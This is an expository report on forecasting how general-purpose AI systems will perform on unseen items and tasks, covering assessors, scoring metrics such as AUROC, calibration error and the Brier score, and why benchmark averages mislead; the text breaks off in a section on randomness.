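# Predicting How General-Purpose AI Will Perform on Unseen Tasks and Explaining Which Items It Fails

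## What is predicted, and how a prediction is scored

General-purpose AI systems are programs that people can apply to many kinds of work without building a new one for each. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which take a request in ordinary language and produce text in reply. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers, and report the share of problems each system solved. These scores describe past results, but someone who wants to use a system needs a forecast of whether it will succeed on a problem whose answer nobody has checked. Researchers who study how to predict AI performance try to supply such forecasts and, where they can, reasons for them.

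The field uses its terms loosely. In this report, an *item* is one question, problem or other input for which someone scores the system's response. Many papers call it an instance. A *task* is a set of items of one kind, and a *benchmark* contains one or more tasks. For example, MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in fourteen subject categories, and its law questions form a task. In one of them, a Detroit drug store owner carries his cash takings into Canada every week without reporting them, loses his case and appeals. The system must choose the outcome of the appeal from ten options.

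When several systems attempt the same items, the results form a *response matrix*, with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure in each cell. Here is a small invented example.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| System C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

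Published rankings usually print only the last column. The prediction problem concerns cells that nobody has observed yet.

### Assessors

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates two problems that are easy to run together. The "base" problem is the one the AI system works on, such as deciding the drug-store appeal. The "alt" problem is to estimate whether the system's output will be valid, where validity can mean correctness, safety or any other measurable outcome. In the simplest case, where the system carries no memory from one request to the next, a solution to the alt problem is an estimated distribution p̂(V | i, s, u). Here V is validity, i the item, s the system and u the user. Work on benchmarks mostly drops the user and lets V be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. What remains is

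P(success | item, system).

An *assessor* is a separate model that estimates this number. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, defines an assessor as a function from an item's features to a value between 0 and 1, and gives each LLM its own assessor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) also allows for an assessor that generalises across systems.

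An assessor does not need to be able to solve an item to predict whether a model will. For the drug-store appeal, one of the assessors in PredictaBoard gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a 0.35 chance of success. This assessor used only an embedding of the question (a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers) and a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. GPT-4o chose the right answer, which does not show that the forecast was bad. Events with a probability of 0.35 happen about one time in three, so judging an assessor requires a batch of forecasts.

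Assessors also differ in when they make their predictions. An anticipative assessor predicts before the system runs. A reactive assessor also uses the system's output, which makes prediction easier but means the system must run even on tasks it will fail. PredictaBoard allows only assessors that don't use the output.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines the unpredictability of a system as the lowest expected loss that any predictor from a stated family, with a stated budget, can achieve. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average validity, 62.5%. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and a logistic curve on that one feature predicts them well. The same is true of system B with fog. Systems C and D require both features, and simple curves seem to fit E and F poorly even with both. A system's predictability therefore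 depends on the features and the kind of predictor used, and a pattern that nobody has found looks just like noise. Some noise is truly random, though. If a system solves an item on 70% of attempts, the best possible forecast for a single attempt is 0.7, which will look wrong on the 30% of attempts that fail.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers in this area routinely claim to predict performance on something "unseen", which in machine learning only means "absent from the training data". An assessor's training data is a response matrix, with a row for each system and a column for each item, and a cell can be absent from it in several ways. Its row may be missing because the system is new, its column may be missing because the item is new, or a whole block of columns may be missing because nobody collected results for that task.

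*New-model prediction* forecasts how a new system will perform on old items. One example is Ruan and colleagues' "observational scaling laws". In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) say that this method can forecast a new model's overall score on a benchmark from measures of the computation behind the model, provided that the analysis already includes the model's family and the method has already processed the benchmark.

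*New-item prediction* covers new items from a familiar task. Pacchiardi and colleagues randomly split the 11,383 items of MMLU-Pro into training, validation and test sets. They built assessors from four text representations and three kinds of classifier for each of 41 LLMs, and tested the resulting 492 system-assessor pairs on the items set aside. Although these items had the same subjects and format as the training items, most pairs did about as well as guessing, some slightly better and some slightly worse.

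*New-task prediction* removes that familiarity. Pacchiardi and colleagues took assessors trained on MMLU-Pro and applied them to all 5,761 items of another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Results got worse. Zhou and colleagues drew the lines more finely, with 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks: they withheld single items, then entire tasks, then entire benchmarks. Withholding a benchmark is the harsher test, because a withheld task can still leave close relatives in the training data. (Take away the physics questions of MMLU-Pro and the chemistry questions may remain.)

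One paper can use "unseen" in more than one of these senses. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) tests a method on new questions from the scenario (a task type or domain) the method was trained on, and also on questions from other scenarios, with very different results. The senses can also combine, as when a new model is given a new item from a new task. In every case, "unseen" describes the assessor's data, so the system under test may still have been trained on the same item.

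### Scoring ten forecasts by hand

Suppose an assessor forecasts one system's performance on ten items, and the system then attempts them. To keep the arithmetic short, the assessor uses only three forecast values.

| Forecast | Items | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The system solved six items and failed four.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the forecasts rank the items. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses an equivalent definition that doesn't involve the curve. Each pair of one solved item and one failed item scores 1 if the solved item had the higher forecast, 0.5 if the forecasts were tied, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average score over all such pairs.

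The 6 solved items and 4 failures form 24 pairs. Each of the three solved items at 0.9 ties with one failure and ranks above the other three, for 3.5 points each and 10.5 together. Each of the two solved items at 0.5 ranks below one failure, ties with one and ranks above two, for 2.5 points each and 5 together. The solved item at 0.2 ties with two failures and ranks below the other two, for 1 point. The total is 16.5 points, and 16.5 / 24 is about 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

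AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the assessor halved all its forecasts, its AUROC would still be 0.69, although the forecasts would imply that the system fails most of the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated assessor can have a high AUROC.

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed rates of success. To measure it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its items that the system solved, and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Zhou and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. In the example only three bins have anything in them:

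- at 0.9 the system solved 0.75, a gap of 0.15;
- at 0.5 it solved 0.67, a gap of 0.17;
- at 0.2 it solved 0.33, a gap of 0.13.

Weighted by 4, 3 and 3 tenths, the gaps contribute 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, so the ECE is 0.15. (Nobody should trust a real ECE from bins this small. One different outcome would move a bin's rate by a quarter or a third.)

In practice, assessors with the same AUROC can also differ in calibration. Zhou and colleagues compared an assessor that uses ratings of what each item demands with another that is a fine-tuned language model. On new items both had an average AUROC of 0.84, but the ECE was 0.011 for the ratings-based assessor and 0.043 for the language model. Either would work for sorting items from safe to risky, but the ratings-based assessor is the better choice for a user who needs items given a 90% chance of success to succeed about 90% of the time.

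The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. If the forecast is 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. Over the ten items the squared differences sum to 2.31, which gives a Brier score of 0.231. A forecaster does best, on average, by giving the true probability, and statisticians call scores with this property "proper". For the item that a system solves 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.25.

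The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. In the example, we can separate the two by replacing each forecast with the success rate the system achieved in that group (0.75, 0.67 and 0.33). The order of the forecasts does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.69. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.231 to 0.208, so miscalibration accounted for 0.023 of the original score.

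### Forecasting the average

Suppose an assessor forecasts 0.6, the system's average, for each of the ten items. All the items fall in one bin, where the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because a constant forecast equal to the success rate q scores q(1 − q).

So an assessor that forecasts 0.6 for every item, with no information about any particular one, is better calibrated than the assessor in the table, and its Brier score is almost as good. A low calibration error reported alone is therefore weak evidence that an assessor is good. The low error may also not carry over to other tasks. If the same assessor still forecasts 0.6 on a task where the system solves 30% of the items, its ECE rises to 0.3. Zhou and colleagues make the same two criticisms of average accuracy as a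 forecast. It cannot discriminate between items, and it stays calibrated only while new items resemble the old ones.

The rule q(1 − q) also makes Brier scores hard to compare across systems. For a system that solves half the items, the lazy forecast scores 0.25. For one that solves 95%, it scores 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the forecast uses no information about individual items. Pacchiardi and colleagues correct for this with a method from the statistician Robert Winkler, which rescales the score so that the lazy forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The ten forecasts in the table score 0.025 on this scale, barely better than the lazy forecast. The better assessors in PredictaBoard reached about 0.15 on new items, with an AUROC near 0.7.

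A buyer choosing between two systems may only want to know what share of a task each will get right, not which items. Averaging an assessor's item forecasts gives an estimate of this share, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls a batch-level prediction. One common measure of the accuracy of such predictions is the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between forecast and actual scores across tasks. If the forecasts for three tasks are 80%, 55% and 30%, and the system scores 70%, 60% and 45%, the errors are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, and their mean is 10 points.

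Errors on individual items can cancel out in a task-level figure. For example, a system might solve five of a task's ten items, while the assessor gives each solved item a 0.1 chance of success and each failed item a 0.9 chance. The average forecast is 0.5, so the error on the whole task is zero. The AUROC is also zero, because the assessor ranks every failed item above every solved one. Accurate forecasts of task scores are useful, but they are not evidence that the assessor can predict which items will fail.

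### Pooling many tasks

Evaluations often cover many tasks, and pooling all the items to compute a single AUROC can make an assessor look far better than it is.

Take two tasks of ten items each. The system solves nine items of the easy task and one item of the hard task. The assessor gives 0.9 to every easy item and 0.1 to every hard one. Within each task all its forecasts are equal, so its AUROC there is 0.5. It has no idea which easy item will fail or which hard item will succeed. Now pool the twenty items. There are ten successes and ten failures, so 100 pairs:

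| Pair | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Success and failure from the same task | 18 | 9 |
| Easy success, hard failure | 81 | 81 |
| Hard success, easy failure | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The assessor has learned only that one task is easier than the other, but it still scores very well. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, and its ECE is zero because the system solved 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

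*It's the Problem, Not the Path* gives the general identity. If λ is the share of pairs whose two members come from the same group, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups).

In the example, the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The share of same-task pairs, λ, shrinks as tasks are added. With ten copies of the easy task and ten of the hard one, the pooled AUROC is still 0.90, but λ falls from 18% to 1.8%.

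Pooling can also produce a low AUROC for an assessor that ranks items well within each task. Suppose the assessor gives 0.4 to the successes and 0.3 to the failure in the easy task, and 0.9 to the success and 0.8 to the failures in the hard task. It ranks the items within each task perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.19 because it scores every item in the hard task above every item in the easy one.

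These are toy numbers, but several papers from 2026 have measured the effect on real data. Most of them study repeated attempts on the same item, one level down, where the algebra is the same. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studies AI agents, systems that work through a problem over many steps. (Its "tasks" are single problems, which this report calls items.) An oracle given only each problem's difficulty, and nothing about the current run, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Among runs of the same problem by the same model, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, because it gives all of those runs the same score. More than 99.9% of the pooled pairs compared different problems or different models. Predictors that used the early steps of the run had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within a problem, which is at or near chance.

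*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds the same pattern in measures of a model's certainty about the words it produces. For one measure, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, but it fell to 0.583 when both answers in a pair were attempts at the same question. The pooled AUROC was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

A predictor can score low within a question even when correct and incorrect answers to it can be partly told apart. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a predictor that uses both the question and the system's answer, and that ranked correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. A predictor that ignores the answer cannot exceed 0.5 on that test, because it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

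Researchers can report a separate figure for each dataset instead of relying on a pooled one. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) includes pooled figures for completeness but does not use them as its headline results, because its data falls into parts of unequal difficulty. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) had already calculated figures for each dataset separately, 260 in all, though for a different reason. A pooled figure would have given too little weight to small datasets. On WinoGrande, a dataset of ambiguous pronouns, the models' own probabilities had an average AUROC of 57.9%, a weakness that a pooled figure could easily have hidden.

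The pooled figure is useful to a firm deciding which kinds of work to give an AI system, because the firm needs an assessor that can tell which tasks are easy for the system and which are hard, particularly if the tasks are new. But the figure does not establish that the assessor can pick out the bad answers within one kind of work. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, report one AUROC for each system over their whole battery of 63 tasks. Those figures show that their forecasts separate successes from failures across the battery, but not how well they do so within a single task.

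### Ranking systems and ranking items

A response matrix can cause another confusion, because a forecast that uses only each system's average can still have a perfect AUROC within every column where it can be computed. If we forecast every cell for systems A, B and C this way, the forecasts are 0.75 throughout A's row, 0.50 throughout B's and 0.25 throughout C's. A and B solved item 2 and C failed it. Both successes have higher forecasts than the failure, so the AUROC for that column is 1. The AUROC for item 3 is also 1. Items 1 and 4 have no pairs to compare, because all three systems had the same result on each.

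System B solved items 1 and 2 and failed items 3 and 4, but the forecast is 0.50 for all four, so the AUROC in its row is 0.5. The same is true for A and C. Averages can be used to rank the *systems* on an item, but not to predict which *items* a system will fail. Pooling all twelve cells gives an AUROC of 0.72, which again looks like modest skill at predicting success, even though the forecasts don't distinguish between items.

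Shang and colleagues compute two versions of AUROC, which they call AUC. The "question-wise" AUC fixes a question and ranks the LLMs, and the "LLM-wise" AUC fixes an LLM and ranks the questions. They leave the simple average out of the LLM-wise comparison because it gives an LLM the same score on every question. Their own method combines a profile of each LLM with an embedding of each question, and they fitted it on each of 11 scenarios in turn. It did well by both measures on new questions from the same scenario. On questions from other scenarios, it could still rank LLMs to some extent, depending on how similar the scenarios were, but its LLM-wise AUC fell much closer to 0.5.

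That drop is worse than it sounds because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of each distribution, the value that only the best tenth of LLMs or questions exceed. If even that figure is near 0.5, the method was close to guessing, or worse, for nine LLMs in ten. One might expect the drop, since a strong system tends to be strong in many scenarios, so knowledge about systems carries over to new ones, but what makes an item hard in one scenario may not apply in the next.

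Someone choosing a system for a known question needs the ranking of systems in that question's column, while someone who already has a system and wants to know when to distrust it needs the ranking of questions in that system's row.

### What an explanation adds

An assessor can forecast failure well without giving a reason for it. In this report, an explanation must name a reason for the failure, and removing that reason must change the forecast.

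In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities, and an item demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has enough of every ability except the second, where the item demands 4 and the system has only 2. The forecast is therefore failure, and the shortfall in the second ability explains why. The same description also gives forecasts for cases that nobody has run. The forecast would change to success if the item were rewritten to demand only 1 of the second ability, or if the system improved enough on that ability alone.

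The claim that the assessor's forecast would change is separate from the claim that the system's result would change. An explanation of the failure needs both, and only an experiment on the system can settle the second.

The drug-store appeal shows how the reasons for a forecast might differ from the reasons for a failure. It was among the five questions that GPT-4o answered correctly despite the assessor's lowest forecasts of success. Pacchiardi and colleagues noticed that these five questions were very long, many of them about law or engineering, while the five confident forecasts of success that proved wrong were for short questions. The assessor may have treated length as a sign of difficulty, but this is a guess from ten items, because the assessor works from an embedding and its output includes no reasons. One could test the guess by shortening the drug-store question without changing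 the legal issue. If the forecast rises, length was a reason for the forecast. If GPT-4o does no better on shortened questions of this kind, length was not a reason for its failures, even if it predicted them well.

This differs from what is usually called explainable AI, which looks for what led a system to a decision after it has been made. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that an LLM asked to explain itself can produce an explanation that merely resembles a human one. A reason given for a forecast is easier to check because it implies a result on an item the system has not yet attempted. But AUROC, ECE and the Brier score do not measure whether an assessor can give such a reason, so two assessors with identical forecasts get identical scores even if only one can explain them.

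## Why a benchmark average does not forecast performance on new tasks

A chess program only plays chess, so its record over many games is a fair test of it. Benchmarks suit programs like this, whose builders know the task in advance. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that benchmarks suit general-purpose systems poorly because users give these systems tasks that nobody anticipated, such as writing a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. They conclude that current evaluation has no scientific foundation for predicting performance on unforeseen tasks.

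Adding tasks does not solve this problem. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, including some on biology and medicine. Wang and colleagues still consider it insufficient for evaluating a general medical assistant, because that job could involve too many different situations.

### The missing premise

A forecast from a benchmark average is a short argument:

1. The system solved 82% of the benchmark's items.
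2. Therefore it will solve about 82% of the items in a new task.

A benchmark average does not support a prediction about a new task without a further premise that connects the two. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call the premise that links data to a claim a "warrant". In their example, people can treat the height of the mercury in a thermometer as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. AI benchmark scores often have no such understanding behind them.

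According to Wang and colleagues, people usually rely on the "unsubstantiated" assumption that performance on a limited number of tasks directly reflects performance on a practically infinite range of them. This would hold if the new task had the same mix of items as the benchmark, or if the system did equally well on every kind of item, but neither is safe to assume.

### When the mix of items changes

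Suppose a benchmark contains only easy and hard items, and system X solves 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If 80% of the items are easy, X scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82%. If only 20% are easy, the same system scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43%. The table adds a system Y, which is worse than X on easy items and better on hard ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Score if 80% are easy | Score if 20% are easy |
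|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95% | 30% | 82% | 43% |
| System Y | 75% | 60% | 72% | 63% |

X leads by ten points on the first mix, and Y leads by twenty on the second. They tie when 60% of the items are easy. A firm whose tasks are mostly hard would choose the wrong system if it relied on a leaderboard built from the first mix.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the average in a general form. Simplified to successes and failures, it is

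performance of system s = Σ p(i) × P(success | i, s),

where p(i) is the share of item i in the mix. The chance of success depends on the system and the item. The shares depend on whoever assembled the benchmark or, in actual use, on whoever sends the requests. A published average combines the two, and a reader cannot separate them again.

Burden contrasts performance with capability, which should not change when the mix of test items changes. For a system that solves mazes, performance is the share of test mazes it solves, while one of its capabilities might be the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test raises the system's performance but does not change that capability.

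*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Its accuracy would have been much higher on a test made up entirely of light-skinned faces, with no change in its ability to classify faces.

X's two success rates, 95% and 30%, are more useful than its score of 82%, since anyone can reweight them for a new mix of the same two kinds of item. But the 30% is itself an average over the hard items. These might include long calculations, which X almost always gets wrong, and obscure facts, which it often knows. If a new task consists entirely of long calculations, a forecast of 30% will be too high. Breaking a score down helps only when the items are grouped by features that affect success.

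### Sampling tasks, or covering them all

Adding items to a benchmark makes its average a more precise estimate only for the population of items it samples, just as a poll estimates the views only of the population it samples. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a score of 82% on 1,000 items is about 1.2 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 84%. This interval applies to further random draws from the same population of items, and X's score of 43% on the harder mix is far outside it. With 100,000 items the interval would shrink to about a quarter of a point on either side of 82%, but the forecast for the harder mix would still be wrong by 39 points.

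*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that general-purpose systems have no single task or distribution of tasks. Benchmark builders therefore have nothing like a pollster's list of voters to sample from, and what they do sample from is usually much narrower than the name of the task suggests. Burden examines HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford that he considers one of the better ones. Its test of sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, used only English film reviews, and both of its summarisation datasets consisted of news articles. A good score on the film reviews is weak evidence of how well a system would judge the sentiment of complaints to a bank.

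Sampling does work when someone can define the population of tasks. A bank could draw a random sample of last year's complaints, test a system on them and get a decent forecast for next month's, as long as customers keep complaining about similar things. The bank could not use the result to forecast how well the system would draft contracts.

The other option is to test every kind of item. Burden notes that the number of test items needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that vary between items. Suppose items differ in ten features, such as length, language and number of reasoning steps, each with five levels. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. The 11,383 MMLU-Pro items that Pacchiardi and colleagues used could cover at most 0.12% of them. An eleventh feature with five levels would raise the total to about 49 million.

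A benchmark would not need an item for every combination if each feature affected success separately. A longer text would then lower the system's score by the same number of points in every language, for example. One baseline and 40 adjustments would describe all 9.8 million combinations, and a modest test could estimate them. This approach requires assuming that we know the relevant features and how they combine, which is still an assumption about untested items. But it is better than assuming that new tasks resemble old ones, because researchers can test it by withholding some combinations and predicting the results.

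### The same average with different failures

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary driving systems, all with an average validity of 62.5%, that show how much a prediction depends on the features of the trip. If system A fails on winding roads and system B fails in fog, the average still gives both the same chance of success on a winding mountain road on a clear day. A passenger who knew where each system fails would choose B for that trip and A for a straight road in fog.

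The failure patterns also affect how people can use the systems. The owner of system A can keep it off winding roads, and it will succeed on more than 62.5% of the remaining trips. The owner of system E has no such rule, because its failures follow no simple pattern in either feature. The paper argues that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is preferable. It also argues that fully verifying general-purpose systems is no longer feasible and that extrapolating from their average accuracy is no longer enough.

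The example makes the problem look easier than it is because the two relevant features, bends and fog, are already chosen. Nobody has identified the equivalent features for a language model that may receive any request.

### From tasks to constructs

Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators look for these features in *constructs*, which are unobserved properties that researchers think underlie performance on many tasks. Their example is spatial reasoning. A system might need it to navigate a new environment, recognise a rotated shape or draft an engine blueprint, so a good measure of it could inform forecasts for all three. They don't recommend this for every purpose. If the goal is a program that drives a car safely, they think it reasonable to test its driving.

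Their framework comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and has three stages. Researchers first identify constructs from expert theory or from patterns in existing results. They then write items that each depend on one construct and as little as possible on others, and estimate each system's level of that construct from its answers. Finally, they check that the measurements are stable and that they predict outcomes people care about, such as user satisfaction.

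The paper claims that if a system excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, we can "confidently predict" its performance as a general medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks, even in medical practices that do not exist yet. The evidence for this claim comes mostly from humans. Long-term studies have found that cognitive ability and self-esteem predict students' grades, and that personality predicts health and choice of occupation. For AI, the paper cites an analysis that reduced the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks to three underlying factors. But that analysis summarised existing scores rather than forecasting new ones.

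Evidence from human test-takers may not carry over to AI. Burden discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of symbols. In humans, a high score correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new kinds of problem. Computer programs have outscored most people on these puzzles since the 1990s, but their designers helped a great deal by encoding the features by hand. A program could conceivably solve every one of the puzzles and do nothing else. The correlation with fluid intelligence holds among test-takers with similar minds.

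Wang and colleagues also warn that reversing the order of questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers, though it hardly affects a person's. They leave open whether two versions of a model belong to the same population. So the human studies show that constructs can support predictions about people, but the same claim about AI systems needs its own evidence.

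A direct test of whether measured abilities predict performance better than a plain average would measure a system's abilities on some tasks, use them to forecast its results on tasks held back from the analysis, and compare the errors with those of the average. It would also need an estimate of what each new item demands. For example, a system's high level of clinical reasoning can't be used to predict its result on an item without knowing how much clinical reasoning the item requires. Zhou and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with withheld tasks and benchmarks.

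Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer more indirect evidence. They analysed which MMLU-Pro items systems tended to pass or fail together, and found one group that seemed to require formal, multi-step quantitative reasoning. Systems' scores on this group correlated with their scores on a graduate-level science benchmark and an Olympiad mathematics benchmark. Scores on items about recall or conceptual understanding correlated only weakly with either. A real construct should produce this pattern. However, GPT-5 drafted the descriptions of the groups, the systems had already taken all three benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues call the findings descriptive.

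### Benchmark scores do correlate

A benchmark average should carry some information about performance on new benchmarks, because systems that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks it compares. For 19 models on five benchmarks, a single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 90% of the variance, although the paper also cites an earlier figure of 66% for 591 models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for cybersecurity tasks, but with only ten models.

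A benchmark average does carry some information about performance on new tasks, particularly about which system is likely to do better. Someone choosing between a strong and a weak system for an unfamiliar task, with no other information, should choose the one with the higher average. But the average becomes less informative as the tasks become more varied. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) finds that two weighted sums of scores are enough to explain 90% of the variance across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a single multiple-choice test of knowledge, while 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards require eight.

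A correlation between scores on two tasks also does not determine how far apart the scores are. If every system scores exactly 40 points lower on a new task than on an old one, the correlation is perfect, but using the old score as a forecast overestimates the new one by 40 points. Correcting this error requires results from at least one system on the new task.

Some of the correlation may also simply reflect the models' overall quality. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove this influence. They trained language models further on one dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and tested them on seven other datasets at several points during training. They calculated how much better or worse a model did on each of the seven than its score on the original dataset would predict,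 and checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one also did so on another. They found no consistent trend. The same pair of datasets could show a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another.

Even the same model's raw scores could differ sharply between unfamiliar datasets. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The models were older, fairly small, and tested on only one type of task, so the result may not hold for current systems.

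These correlations contain no information about individual items. Randomly shuffling each system's successes and failures among the items within each benchmark would make the record of which items it failed meaningless, but every average would stay the same, and so would every correlation between benchmarks.

Two systems with the same benchmark average can fail different items. If each solves 80 of 100 items, they could fail the same 20, or they could fail entirely different ones and so have different results on 40 items. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that language models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of items. It also cites an analysis that found roughly five times as many dimensions of performance in item-level results as in benchmark-level results.

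### Publishing results item by item

Researchers can study these differences only if someone publishes the response matrix, and in 2023 hardly anyone did. Burnell and colleagues cited an earlier analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They asked researchers to release every system's result on every item, along with the items and any annotations. One of their reasons was a breast cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had detected, a failure that its average didn't show.

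Jiang and colleagues make the same case three years later, with examples of faults that averages hide. One example is a set of 1,000 items meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models passed them, the groups matched the correct answers (sheep, mouse, cat or wolf). The models' scores seem to have depended partly on which animals they tended to name, so a good average on this task is doubtful evidence of deductive ability.

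In an analysis of 567 MMLU items, there were some on which models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. Such an item may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, but a benchmark average gives it the same weight as any other item.

If benchmark items are published, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores misleading. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who have access and those who don't, and that open data helps outsiders detect contamination. This only partly addresses the problem, because detecting contamination doesn't undo it. A benchmark's owners could publish the response matrix and withhold the text of the items. That would be enough for methods that use only the pattern of successes and failures, but not for assessors that have to read the item.

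Several public collections now exist. OpenEval, which Jiang and colleagues maintain, holds more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million scored responses. The Messier collection covers AI agents, with 923,158 records from 745 agents on 11,891 items. Testing every agent on every item would produce almost 8.9 million results, so about nine in ten would be missing even if no two records covered the same agent and item. Coverage is also uneven. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, has results from 192 agents, while a set of 1,000 legal items has results from five.

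The largest collection by number of systems is *Every Eval Ever*, a shared format and database for evaluation results. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with more than 200,000 aggregate results (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Contributors do not have to include item-level results, so these totals overstate how much of the data can help predict individual failures.

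The database also records the conditions of each test, which can greatly affect scores. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differ because the evaluators used different software to run the test. An assessor trained on results from both sources without a record of the software could mistake this difference for one between systems or items.

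## Why a system passes one item and fails another

A 0 in a response matrix shows that a system failed an item, but not why. The item may be hard for nearly every system, or this system may be weak at that kind of item. The item's wording may have caused the failure. The system may have failed by chance and would pass on a second attempt. The systems that passed may have been trained on the item, or the answer key may be wrong.

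These causes differ in how well they predict new results. If most systems fail an item, a new system probably will too. Luck does not carry over even to the same system's next attempt, and a failure caused by a wrong answer key is not evidence about the system. Researchers separate the causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty shared by most systems | Give the same items to many systems |
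| Strengths and weaknesses of one system | Compare its results on each kind of item with what its overall level would imply |
| Wording and format | Rewrite the item without changing the answer |
| Randomness | Give the same item to the same system repeatedly |
| Familiarity from training | Change the details of the item, or test whether the system can recite it |
| Faulty items or grading | Ask experts to check the item and the grading |

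Most published matrices have only one attempt per cell, which is too few to separate luck from a system's particular strengths. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of LLM-graded benchmarks, uses three runs per cell because noise can't be estimated from a single run. For AI agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends repeating the runs and, ideally, the grading, since variation in the grading can be mistaken for variation in the agent's performance.

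### Randomness and the limit it sets

An LLM generates text in small pieces called tokens, usually drawing each one at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same system can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Burden defines a system's performance on a single item as the expected value of this random response. For an item scored as pass or fail, this is the true success rate p, the share of passes over an unlimited number of attempts.

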